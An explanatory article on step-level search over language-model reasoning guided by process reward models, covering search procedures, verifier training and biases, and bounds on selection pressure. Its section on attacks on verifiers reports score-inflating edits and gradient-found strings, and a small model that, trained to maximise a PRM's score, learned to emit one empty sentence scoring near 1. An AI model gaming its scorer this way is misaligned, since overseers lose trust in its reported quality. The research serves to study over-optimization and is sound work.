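# Step-by-step search over reasoning and agent actions, and how its selection pressure compounds

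## How a model's output is searched step by step

Step-by-step search is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes several candidates for the next step of its answer, a scoring program rates them, and the model continues only from those with the highest scores. This repeats until the answer is complete. Most experiments use mathematics problems, though the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also lists uses in machine translation, function calling and multi-agent systems.

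A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same question asked twice can get two different solutions. Models also tend to do better on hard questions when they write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A user can therefore try to get better answers by using more computation when the model runs, which is called test-time compute. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) divides the methods into internal ones, where the model writes a longer chain of thought, and external ones, where a system samples several candidates and a scorer guides the choice among them. Search is an external method, but it can be combined with internal ones, because a model that already reasons at length can still supply the candidates.

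Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, describe any such system as a proposer and a verifier. The proposer is the base model, the language model before any selection, and it writes in steps. A step is whatever the system generates between two selections, which may be a line or paragraph of reasoning, a block of tokens or, for an agent, one action. Experiments on mathematics often split the text into steps at blank lines. The steps written so far form a prefix, and the depth, T, is the number of steps from start to finish. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, picture everything a model could write as a tree, with the problem at the root, a prefix at every branching point and a complete output at every leaf. Search procedures differ in where they spend computation in this tree.

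A verifier is any learned or prompted model that scores complete or partial outputs. An outcome verifier scores only complete outputs, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step or prefix. The PRM in *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives each step of a solution a score between 0 and 1. A general language model can also score steps. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes asking one whether a step is correct and using its confidence in "Yes" as the score.

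Some PRMs estimate whether a step is correct given the steps before it. Others, including the one Snell and colleagues use, give a value estimate, which is the chance that the base model will reach the right answer if it continues from this prefix. A true but useless step can score well on correctness without raising the value estimate.

The verifier's score is an estimate, so picking the highest of many scores tends to favour candidates the verifier has overrated. Someone who chooses a holiday flat by its photographs will probably get a decent one from a list of three. In a list of three thousand, the best photographs were probably taken with a wide-angle lens that makes the flat look bigger than it is, and past some point a longer list leads to a worse choice. Over-optimization is the same problem in search, where the verifier's score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving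 or started to fall.

A search's selection pressure is how far it moves the outputs away from what the base model would produce. The usual measure is the KL divergence. If p(y) is the probability that the base model writes output y, and q(y) is the probability that the search returns it, the divergence is the sum over all outputs of q(y) · ln(q(y)/p(y)). It is measured in nats and is zero when the search leaves these probabilities unchanged.

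### Choosing once, among complete outputs

Best-of-N, the simplest procedure, takes a problem and a number N. The base model writes N complete outputs independently. The verifier scores each output only after it is complete, so the scores don't affect what the model writes. The system then returns the output with the highest score and discards the rest.

If the verifier is a PRM, the system has to reduce the step scores to one number per output. Zeng and colleagues compare three ways to do this: taking the minimum, the last score or the average. A solution with step scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 gets 0.3 by the minimum, 0.9 by the last score and 0.7 by the average, so the choice can change which output wins. Zeng and colleagues got the largest gains from the minimum, whereas Snell and colleagues found that the last score worked best for their PRM, so there seems to be no general rule.

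Many papers also use a weighted version, which adds up the scores of outputs that reach the same final answer. If three outputs answer 13, 13 and 7, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, plain best-of-3 returns 7, but the weighted version returns 13 because the two scores for 13 add up to 1.1. Uscidda and colleagues call the weighted version "best-of-N", so best-of-N figures from different papers may come from different procedures.

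Best-of-N can only return a correct answer if at least one of the N outputs is correct. The share of problems for which this happens, called coverage, is therefore the upper limit on a selector's accuracy. A selector can fall well short of that limit. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 responses per question from one open model on 120 competition problems. A single response was right 75.56% of the time, and coverage at 80 was 91.67%. But when they picked the response with the highest average log-probability per token, a crude stand-in for a verifier, accuracy was 65.83%, lower than for a single response.

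### Choosing at every step

Best-of-N wastes computation by completing outputs that went wrong early. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the appeal of earlier checks with a monkey at a typewriter that has 26 keys and a perfect checker. If the checker looks after every letter, the monkey needs 26 tries per letter on average, or 78 for a three-letter word. If it looks only at whole words, the monkey needs an average of 26³, or 17,576, tries at the word. The argument depends on the checker being perfect, and no learned verifier is.

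Step-level best-of-n applies the idea directly. The base model writes n candidates for the next step, the verifier scores them, and the system appends the best one to the prefix and deletes the rest. Then it repeats, and after T rounds one complete output comes out. (Small n counts candidates per step; capital N counts complete outputs.)

This works well when the verifier is right. Uscidda and colleagues show a run on a problem that asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0), where f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2). The first five steps are correct and score between 0.96 and 1.0. At the sixth, the base model has to add 6/3, 5/3 and 1. Its first attempt gives 12/3 and scores 0.11. The second makes the same mistake and scores 0.06. The third gives the correct answer, 14/3, and scores 0.95. Their procedure accepts the first candidate that scores above a threshold, here 0.5, instead of the best of a fixed number, but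 step-level best-of-3 would have chosen the same one from these candidates.

The following example shows the opposite case. Four friends buy one £15 ticket each, get £8 off the whole order, and split the bill equally. The task is to find how much each friend pays. The full price is £60, the discount leaves £52, and each pays £13. Here is a run of step-level best-of-3 over three steps, with invented scores.

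| Selection | Candidate step | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four tickets at £15 cost £60 | 0.93 | kept |
| 1 | Four tickets at £15 cost £45 | 0.07 | deleted |
| 1 | Four tickets at £15 cost £64 | 0.04 | deleted |
| 2 | £8 off each ticket makes £32 off, so the bill is £28 | 0.88 | kept |
| 2 | £8 off the order leaves £52 | 0.84 | deleted |
| 2 | £8 off the order leaves £54 | 0.10 | deleted |
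| 3 | £28 divided by 4 is £7 each | 0.79 | kept |
| 3 | £28 divided by 4 is £8 each | 0.08 | deleted |
| 3 | Each friend pays £28 | 0.05 | deleted |

At the second step, the wrong candidate wins by 0.04. It misreads the question, but it is fluent and its arithmetic is correct. Every later candidate starts from £28, so the verifier can only choose the neatest division of the wrong bill. Its lower score at the third step, 0.79, may reflect the error, but the procedure can't use that information because it has already discarded the £52 candidate.

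### Keeping several prefixes

Beam search hedges against such a slip by keeping more than one prefix. The number it keeps after each selection is the beam width, b. The base model writes e continuations of each kept prefix, the verifier scores all b × e candidates together, and the best b survive. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses b = 4 with e set to 4, 8 or 12, so that the verifier ranks 16, 32 or 48 candidates per round. In pseudocode:

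```
input: problem x, beam width b, continuations e, maximum depth T

beam = b copies of x
repeat up to T times:
    pool = empty list
    for each prefix p in beam:
        if p is complete:
            add p to pool
        else:
            sample e next steps from the base model
            add p + step to pool, for each step
    score everything in pool with the verifier
    beam = the b highest-scoring members of pool
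    if everything in beam is complete: stop
return the highest-scoring complete output in beam
```

Two settings of this loop reproduce the earlier procedures. With b = 1, the loop generates e continuations of a single prefix and keeps the best at each step, which is greedy selection, or step-level best-of-n with n = e. With e = 1, each prefix gets one continuation, so the pool holds exactly b members and the loop keeps them all until its last line picks one complete output, which is best-of-N with N = b. Joo and Klabjan (2026) note both reductions in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, instead treat best-of-N as a beam search of depth 1, in which the whole output is a single step.

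On the ticket problem, a beam of width 2 would have kept both the £28 and the £52 prefix after the second selection, as long as no continuation of the £45 mistake outscored either of them. If the line "£52 divided by 4 is £13 each" then scores 0.95, the search returns the correct answer. This protection is limited because nothing in the loop requires the surviving prefixes to differ, so all b of them can be near-copies that descend from one bad step.

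Notation differs between papers. Snell and colleagues write N for the number of candidates per round and M for what they call the beam width, but their M is the number of continuations of each kept prefix, and N/M prefixes survive. With N = 256 and M = 4, their search keeps 64 prefixes and continues each in 4 ways. (In a figure caption, however, they describe keeping the top M.) Dalal and colleagues use one number, k, for both the kept prefixes and the continuations of each, which gives k² candidates. At the end of the search, Zeng and colleagues return the single highest-scoring output, whereas Snell and colleagues put all N final candidates through the weighted vote.

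Beam search with lookahead changes only how candidate steps are scored. The base model first generates up to k further steps from each candidate at temperature 0, a setting that always takes the most probable token. The verifier then scores the end of this short rollout, and the candidate receives that score. With k = 0 this is ordinary beam search. On the ticket problem, a lookahead of one step could have kept even greedy search from choosing the misreading. If the most probable continuations are the two clean divisions, the misreading's score drops from 0.88 to 0.79 and the correct step's score rises from 0.84 to 0.95. Lookahead relies on the verifier making better estimates closer to the answer, which is plausible but depends on the verifier, and the extra steps require more computation.

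### Procedures that can go back

Greedy best-first search keeps a list of every prefix that it has scored but not yet continued. Each round, it takes the highest-scoring entry from anywhere in the tree, has the base model write continuations, scores them and adds them to the list. It stops when a complete output has the highest score on the list or the budget runs out. Until then, it doesn't have to discard low-scoring entries.

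On the ticket problem, best-first search starts down the same wrong path. It continues the £60 prefix, then the £28 prefix at 0.88, and gets the £7 answer at 0.79. The £52 prefix, at 0.84, is now the best entry on the list, so the search goes back to it, finds £13 at 0.95 and returns that. Had the verifier given the £7 answer 0.90, the search would have stopped there with the wrong answer, so the ability to go back only helps if the wrong path eventually scores badly. Best-first search also has to compare short prefixes with long ones, whose scores may not be equally reliable. Classical versions guarantee an optimal result under certain conditions, including that the scores never understate what a branch can still achieve, but a learned verifier's scores aren't guaranteed to meet those conditions.

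Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) backtracks more systematically. It keeps a value and a visit count for each prefix in the tree and repeatedly runs four phases, which *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025) lists as selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation.

1. Selection. The search walks down from the root and at each branching moves to the child with the largest value of Q(child) + c · √(ln n(parent) / n(child)), where Q is the child's current value, n counts visits and c is a constant that sets how much to explore.
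2. Expansion. At a prefix with no children yet, the base model writes several next steps, and the search attaches them to the tree.
3. Simulation. The base model continues from there to a complete output, and the verifier (or an exact check, where there is one) scores the result.
4. Backpropagation. The search carries that score back up the path and updates the values and visit counts along the way.

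The square-root term brings the search back to neglected branches. Suppose a prefix has had ten visits, eight to a child with value 0.8 and two to a child with value 0.6. With c = 0.5, the formula gives about 1.07 for the first child and 1.14 for the second, so the next visit goes to the child with the lower value. The tree therefore grows most along promising branches, but the search still explores the others.

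Some differences between implementations matter for over-optimization. Textbook MCTS gives a prefix the average result of the simulations below it. Zeng and colleagues use the maximum instead, and they simulate by always taking the step with the highest PRM score. With a maximum, one output with a mistakenly high score raises the value of every prefix above it, and later visits cannot lower those values.

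Snell and colleagues regard lookahead search as MCTS without the random exploration. They argue that exploration mostly serves to learn a value function, which a trained PRM already provides. This is reasonable if the PRM is accurate, but it overlooks that exploration also lets the search revisit a prefix whose score was too low.

Other methods can go back with less computation. Tree of Thoughts, an early method in which the language model rates its own partial solutions, can run breadth-first or depth-first, according to the overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026). The breadth-first form is the same as beam search (*ReProbe*, 2025), while a depth-first search can back up when a path looks bad. The procedure of Uscidda and colleagues tries up to 32 candidates for a step. If none passes, it can stop, take the best rejected candidate, delete the previous step and redo it,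 or start again from scratch. The default setting allows at most eight such rescues. When the system redoes a step, it draws new candidates, so it returns to the same place in the tree but may not reproduce the text it deleted.

Step-level best-of-n, beam search and beam search with lookahead, by contrast, never return to a discarded prefix, so they can permanently lose a viable one. Joo and Klabjan formally define a prefix as viable if at least one complete output that begins with it ends in the right answer. If a search deletes every viable prefix it holds, it can no longer reach the right answer. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it deletes nothing until the outputs are complete.

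Under this definition, a prefix that contains a mistake is still viable if some continuation corrects the mistake. After the £28 step, the base model could in principle have written "wait, the discount applies to the whole order". Whether the search recovers depends on how likely the base model is to write such a sentence and how the verifier scores a step that contradicts the one before it.

A search can safely delete a partial output that fails a test if failure guarantees that no completion can be correct. Hariri and colleagues call such a test "sound for rejection." An exact rule check in a puzzle may qualify. Learned verifiers generally do not, so deleting a partial output based on their scores risks discarding one that could have led to a correct answer.

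### Granularity: how often the verifier looks

Best-of-N and beam search differ greatly in how often they call the verifier. Chen and colleagues put them on one scale with VG-Search (for "variable granularity"), whose parameter g is the number of generation steps between two verifier calls. A generation step is a chunk of text that ends at the next blank line. If a full solution has L chunks, the search makes about L/g selections, so the depth T shrinks as g grows. For a 12-chunk solution, g = 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 12, 6, 4 and 3 selections.

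In each cycle, the verifier scores b × e candidates and the search keeps the best b. The base model extends each of these by g − 1 chunks without branching, then writes e alternatives for the next chunk, which the verifier scores in the next cycle. When g = 1, there is no unbranched stretch, so the procedure is beam search. According to the paper, it becomes best-of-N when g = L.

The match is looser at that end than at the other. Because the search prunes before it extends, it generates the long stretch for only b candidates per cycle. With b = e = 4 and L = 10, the paper's compute formula gives 52 chunks at g = 10, while 16 complete outputs take 160. The two totals are equal only when e = 1. It is safer to treat g as a setting for how often selection happens than as an exact link between the two procedures.

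The reason for adjusting g is that many verifier calls give the search little information. In the paper's measurements, more than half of the score differences across two chunks were less than 1% of the score range. The most accurate setting of g depended on the base model, the budget and the difficulty of the problem.

### Counting the budget

Whether one search procedure beats another at equal compute depends on how compute is measured. Snell and colleagues count sampled answers. By this measure, best-of-N uses N samples, a beam search with N candidates per round also uses N, and lookahead of k steps uses N × (k + 1). Uscidda and colleagues count generated tokens, including those in rejected candidates, because commercial services charge by the token. Chen and colleagues count arithmetic operations (FLOPs) for the base model and verifier together.

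These counts can differ widely. The table below assumes solutions of ten equal steps and 16 candidates per round. The beam searches keep 4 prefixes and generate 4 continuations of each.

| Procedure | Sampled answers | Steps generated | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 160 | 16 |
| Step-level best-of-16 | 16 | 160 | 160 |
| Beam search | 16 | 160 | 160 |
| Beam search, lookahead k = 3 | 64 | up to 640 | 160 |
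| VG-Search, g = 2 | 16 | 100 | 80 |

Best-of-16 and beam search have the same values in the first two columns but differ tenfold in the third. How much that matters depends on how much compute a verifier call takes. Chen and colleagues assume that a call takes about as much as generating a single token with a model of the verifier's size, so the difference hardly matters in their totals. At 64 outputs per problem, beam search uses only half a percent more compute than best-of-N. But they also report that verification takes up a notable share of the waiting time. A verifier that writes out its own reasoning before it scores would take more compute and more time.

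Beam search can also take longer to run than best-of-N, which can write all its outputs in parallel. At every selection, a beam search has to wait for the longest candidate step to finish before the verifier can rank the pool. However, candidates that share a prefix can share the stored computation for it, so branching takes less computation than the token count suggests. Dalal and colleagues needed about a week on one A100 graphics processor for a single school subject and random seed, with 16 candidates per round and at most 24 rounds.

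Hariri and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against total compute, including discarded text, verifier calls and any preliminary work. Published comparisons often omit some of this. For example, Snell and colleagues choose the search method for each problem based on its difficulty, which they estimate from 2,048 sampled answers per problem. Their search budgets go up to 256 answers and do not include those samples.

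## How step verifiers are trained and where their scores go wrong

A PRM that judges whether steps are correct and one that estimates value can rank the same candidates differently. Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One candidate step begins "1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10". This is correct, but it leaves 96 additions to do, and a model that gets each one right 97% of the time will reach the right total only about 5% of the time. Another candidate pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, but gives the number of pairs as 49 instead of 50. If the base model recounts the pairs in seven runs out of ten, this prefix still has a 70% chance of ending in the right total, 5,050. The PRM that judges correctness should therefore score the long addition higher, while the one that estimates value should score the miscounted pairing higher.

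Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that a PRM should judge correctness, a fixed property of a step. They add that value estimates may suit search better because they reflect where a step leads. But a value estimate applies only to the model that completes the solution, and a model that never makes addition errors would finish the first route every time. Value estimation also counts a right answer as a success even if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

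### Where the labels come from

Most process reward models start as language models. Zhang and colleagues take a mathematics model, replace the part that predicts the next token with two layers that output a single number, and train the resulting model on a label for each step.

People wrote the early step labels. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, and Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gave annotators detailed instructions for labeling each step. Their dataset, PRM800K, is still a standard source of training data, but human labels are expensive, so much later work uses automatic ones.

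Math-Shepherd (Wang and colleagues, 2024) labels each step using sampled completions. Zhang and colleagues applied this method to about 500,000 problems with known answers. They generated six to eight solutions per problem and had a model complete each solution eight times from every step. A step's soft label is the share of its eight completions that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

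Eight completions give a rough estimate of the chance of success from a prefix. If the true chance is 0.3, the soft label has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 8), or about 0.16. The label is 0.5 or higher in 19% of cases and zero in 6%. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many completions.

Hard labels can mark a flawed prefix as correct, and more sampling makes this more likely. If each completion from a prefix has a 30% chance of succeeding, at least one of eight succeeds 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸), which makes the label 1. That label is right if the prefix is sound, but wrong if the prefix contains a mistake that the model repaired in the successful completions. With 32 completions, a prefix with such a mistake would almost always be labeled correct. In effect, a hard label tests whether the model can still reach the right answer from a prefix. Even so, when Zhang and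 colleagues required more of the eight completions to succeed before they called a step correct, the resulting PRMs got worse.

A language model can also supply the labels by judging steps directly. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, go through each solution paragraph by paragraph and stop at the first error. These labels mark whether a step is correct, but a PRM trained on them may miss the same errors the judge misses.

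The labeling method that takes the least work checks only the final answer and gives every prefix of the solution the same label. For any one prefix, the label is a value estimate from a single completion, with a standard deviation of 0.46 when the true chance of a correct final answer is 0.3. The errors partly average out over many similar prefixes, but the label still does not identify which step went wrong.

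### Comparing the labels

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on different labels and tested them in two ways. One was accuracy in best-of-8, which depends only on the final answer. The other was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first error, if there was one (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, *ProcessBench*). A verifier has to find that error or report that there is none. The verifier's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones.

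| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions, Zhang and colleagues' data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human marks (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Apart from the Math-Shepherd row, the two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. Human labels produced the best error detector with the least data, but the best-of-8 differences are small, and none of the four PRMs beat a plain majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

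Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by the fact that base models often reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Best-of-8 rewards a PRM for choosing such solutions. On the ProcessBench cases with a right answer and a wrong step, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of cases on average, and the one trained on human marks in 38.2%. (These are averages over four problem sets, one of which has only seven such cases.)

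They also found that several public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses. They think tuning for best-of-N had turned these PRMs into something close to outcome verifiers. For PRMs trained on completions, a less worrying explanation is that a value estimate should drop at the end if the answer is wrong. Either way, a search gets much of the verifier's information after it has made most of its choices.

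An outcome verifier can also judge individual steps to some extent. When Zhang and colleagues ran one on every prefix of the ProcessBench solutions, it scored an F1 of 38.9, better than several PRMs, although it was about ten times their size. Their remedy was to keep only the training examples where the judge and the sampled completions agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, but training on the rest worked as well on ProcessBench as training on the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, also trained with this filter, reached an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6%.

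### Kinds of error

One verifier can mislead a search much more than another with the same average accuracy if their errors are distributed differently. Random noise, such as that in labels based on eight completions, may vary from one candidate to the next, so a lucky score at one step won't necessarily carry over to the next.

A bias that similar prefixes share lasts longer. Suppose a verifier in the ticket problem overrates every continuation of the £28 bill by 0.2. The ranking within that branch doesn't change, but a beam can fill up with those continuations and lose the correct £52. Rescoring the candidates with the same verifier won't help, because the error is the same every time.

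*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM recognised 95% of the correct steps in the PRMBench benchmark but only 31% of the wrong ones. A language model generated the benchmark's errors and people then checked them, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). Agrawal and colleagues trace the bias to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct although only 14.2% of complete solutions are, so a PRM can do well in training by leaning towards marking steps correct. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it scores, leaned the other way, recognising 52% of the correct steps and 74% of the wrong ones.

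An alternative training method shows the process reward model (PRM) a correct and an incorrect step after the same prefix and trains it to score the correct one higher. For harder comparisons, the method also uses later steps from the same solution as wrong answers, since a true statement can still come too early. On PRMBench, this reduced the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%.

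Agrawal and colleagues consider wrongly accepted outputs worse than wrongly rejected ones, and they prove this for best-of-N. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, and suppose a yes-or-no verifier accepts all of these and a share α of the wrong ones. As N grows, accuracy approaches p / (p + (1 − p)α). With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, it can't exceed about 68%. If the verifier instead rejects some correct outputs but never accepts a wrong one, accuracy still approaches 100%, but more slowly. That guarantee does not extend to beam search, where one wrong rejection can delete the last viable prefix.

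Errors can also depend on which model wrote the training solutions and completions. A strong model may be able to finish a solution from a step where a weak one would fail, so value estimates trained on one model can be wrong for a search that uses the other. Zhang and colleagues' evidence on changing the base model is suggestive at best. Their smaller PRM beat majority voting on solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model (67.6% against 66.2%) but not on those from a 72-billion-parameter model (69.9% against 70.2%). However, its training data came from models of both sizes, so the PRM may just have been too weak to check the larger model's work.

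There is clearer evidence that PRM scores are less reliable on unfamiliar problems. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested the same small PRM and found that its scores tracked correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, the two problem sets used in its training, than on other sets. (They also found the scores less reliable far from the end of a solution.) In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the PRM trained on 860,000 completion-labelled samples located 62.3% of errors in solutions to GSM8K's school word problems, but only 12.1% in solutions to Omni-MATH's Olympiad-level problems. Search may make this worse if it selects steps unlike anything in the training data.

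A verifier's reliance on surface patterns is perhaps the easiest error for a search to exploit, because the same pattern can earn a high score at every step. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a small PRM solutions without the question. Best-of-16 accuracy fell from 66.5% to 66.1%, compared with 64.4% without selection. When they kept the question but replaced its numbers, the scores changed much more. The PRM seems to check mainly whether the text is consistent. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a solution usually restates enough of the question for a reader to reconstruct it. But it fits the ticket problem, where every line after the misreading is consistent with it.

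### Attacks on verifiers

A verifier's accuracy on ordinary solutions is a poor guide to how it will behave when something selects for its mistakes. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) therefore edited solutions in ways that should not change their correctness. They had a Llama model write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems, then put an error into the middle of half of the solutions. Their edits added redundant restatements, reordered independent steps, or inserted words such as "clearly". The table gives the share of the 4,687 retained solutions whose score rose by more than 10% of its original value.

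| PRM | Restatements added | Steps reordered | Confident words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

These rates count only the increases. When restatements were added, Math-Shepherd's average score fell slightly, by 0.027. A uniform increase would also be harmless, because selection depends on rank. More telling, the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correctness fell from 0.381 to about 0.23 when the steps were reordered. RLHFlow-PRM looks robust, but its correlation was only 0.10 before the reordering. Some of the reordered solutions may also have deserved a lower score. Human annotators judged 11.3% of the reorderings in a sample invalid. The study excluded invalid cases, but people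 checked only 500 edited solutions.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for mild edits. Rephrasing a solution or changing its wordiness moved the average scores of two 7-billion-parameter PRMs by at most 0.04. But inserting a false assumption lowered the Skywork PRM's score by only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for the Qwen PRM.

They then used the PRMs' gradients to search for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimised the strings on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition, and tested them on eight from AIME 2025. On the 2025 solutions, the average score from a Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork PRM's average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the Qwen PRM's fell. For this attack, then, the paper's evidence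 that leading PRMs are "systematically exploitable" comes from one small model and sixteen solutions. Ordinary search is also a weaker attack, because it uses only the scores and has to choose among steps that the base model writes.

In their third experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model to maximise PRM scores on AIME problems. With the small Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Rephrasing the trained model's solutions to new problems lowered their average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The original model's solutions averaged 0.246, so 43% of the gain came from style. Rephrasing had hardly affected ordinary solutions, though that test used the larger PRM. A test on ordinary text may therefore miss a weakness that appears under optimisation.

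With the Qwen PRM, the model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no error and scored close to 1. Base models also write empty steps now and then, and a step-level search with a verifier that scores correctness could keep choosing them, although search can't make the model write them more often, as training can. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) turns this kind of attack into a training method, in which one model learns to write wrong steps that fool the PRM while the PRM learns to catch them.

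### Combining the step scores

The effect of one inflated score depends on how the system combines a solution's step scores. For example, a four-step solution whose second step is wrong might have scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The table shows what happens if the verifier misses the error and gives that step 0.9, if it inflates the last step to 1.0, or if the solution adds four restatements before the last step, each scored 0.99. The other scores stay the same in each case.

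| Rule | Original | Error missed | Last step inflated | Restatements added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

An inflated score raises the minimum of the step scores only if it belongs to the weakest step. The product behaves similarly but also penalises length, because each extra step multiplies it by a number below 1. An inflated score at a middle step leaves the last score unaffected only if the error doesn't carry over into later scores.

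A solution's mean step score is easy to raise by adding steps. Shihab and colleagues show that adding m steps with average score s to a solution of k steps with average score r changes the mean by (s − r) · m / (k + m), so the mean rises whenever the added steps score above the existing average. This may partly explain why their results for the Qwen PRM look so much worse than those of Tiwari and colleagues, who used the minimum step score and changed the wording without adding steps.

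Zhang and colleagues recommend using the product or minimum of the step scores for PRMs that judge correctness, and the last score for PRMs trained on completions. A value estimate at the last step already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying several such estimates counts the same risk repeatedly. Their measurements only partly support this recommendation. The last score was the best rule for the larger Skywork PRM (65.6%, against 64.8% for the product), but the worst of the three for the original Math-Shepherd PRM (64.1%, against 64.5% for the minimum).

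Cinquin and colleagues compared six ways to combine step scores in best-of-8 on 23 sets of problems, using a PRM that Zhang and colleagues had trained to judge correctness. Using only the last step's score gave 72.7% accuracy, and the minimum, mean and product were within a point of that, with no significant differences. The maximum gave 68.8% and the sum 67.6%. With the maximum, one inflated step score is enough for a solution to win, and the sum favors solutions with more steps.

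In step-level best-of-n, all candidates share the same earlier scores, so the last score, product and mean rank them identically. The minimum can tie candidates when an earlier step scored lower than their new steps. The choice of scoring rule matters more in beam search, where branches can have different prefixes. If the search uses the last score, an inflated step score directly affects only one selection, but if it uses the product or mean, that score raises the branch's total score at every later selection. However, Cinquin and colleagues found almost the same accuracy in beam search with the latest score (71.8%) and with a cumulative score (71.9%).

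## How much selection the steps add up to

Choosing the best of four candidate steps changes the output only a little. A fifth candidate from the base model would score higher than the chosen step one time in five, since each of the five is equally likely to have the highest score. But a search that makes this choice at each of twenty steps can move the output much further from the base model than best-of-4 over complete outputs, even though both generate the same amount of text.

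### One selection

Best-of-n can return a given candidate only if at least one of its n samples is that candidate. If the base model writes the candidate with probability p, this happens with probability at most n · p. The likelihood ratio, the candidate's probability after selection divided by its probability before, is therefore at most n, whatever the verifier's scores. If the base model makes a mistake once in a thousand tries, best-of-4 returns that mistake at most four times in a thousand.

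The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that the search returns. To calculate it, give each candidate its percentile u in the base model's own output, ranked by score, so that a random candidate's u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile is below u only if all n samples are below u, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n · uⁿ⁻¹) for the winner. Since the winner's average ln u is −1/n, this comes to

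ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 4, that is 1.386 − 0.75, about 0.64 nats. Many papers treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound. The calculation above assumes no two samples are the same. In practice, a likely candidate can appear several times among the n samples, and the extra copies add no new options for the verifier to choose from.

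### Many selections

The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If each selection can multiply a step's probability by up to n, then T selections can multiply the output's probability by up to n^T.

The KL divergence for complete outputs is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the prefixes that the search reaches. Each step's divergence is at most the bound for one selection, so the total over T steps is at most T · (ln n − (n − 1)/n).

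Beirami and colleagues prove this for blockwise best-of-n, which is step-level best-of-n with a block of tokens as the step. Their version allows outputs of different lengths and uses the average number of blocks in the search's outputs, so a verifier that scores long outputs higher also raises the bound. The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it holds for a poor PRM, a perfect checker, and scores that depend on the whole prefix.

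The next table applies both bounds to 20-step outputs with n = 4, for searches that select after every step, every second step, every fourth step or only at the end. The last column gives the N at which best-of-N over complete outputs would have the same KL bound.

| Selections | Steps generated | Largest likelihood ratio | KL bound (nats) | Best-of-N with the same KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
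| 1 | 80 | 4 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 5 | 80 | 1,024 | 3.2 | 64 |
| 10 | 80 | about 1 million | 6.4 | 1,580 |
| 20 | 80 | about 1.1 trillion | 12.7 | 914,000 |

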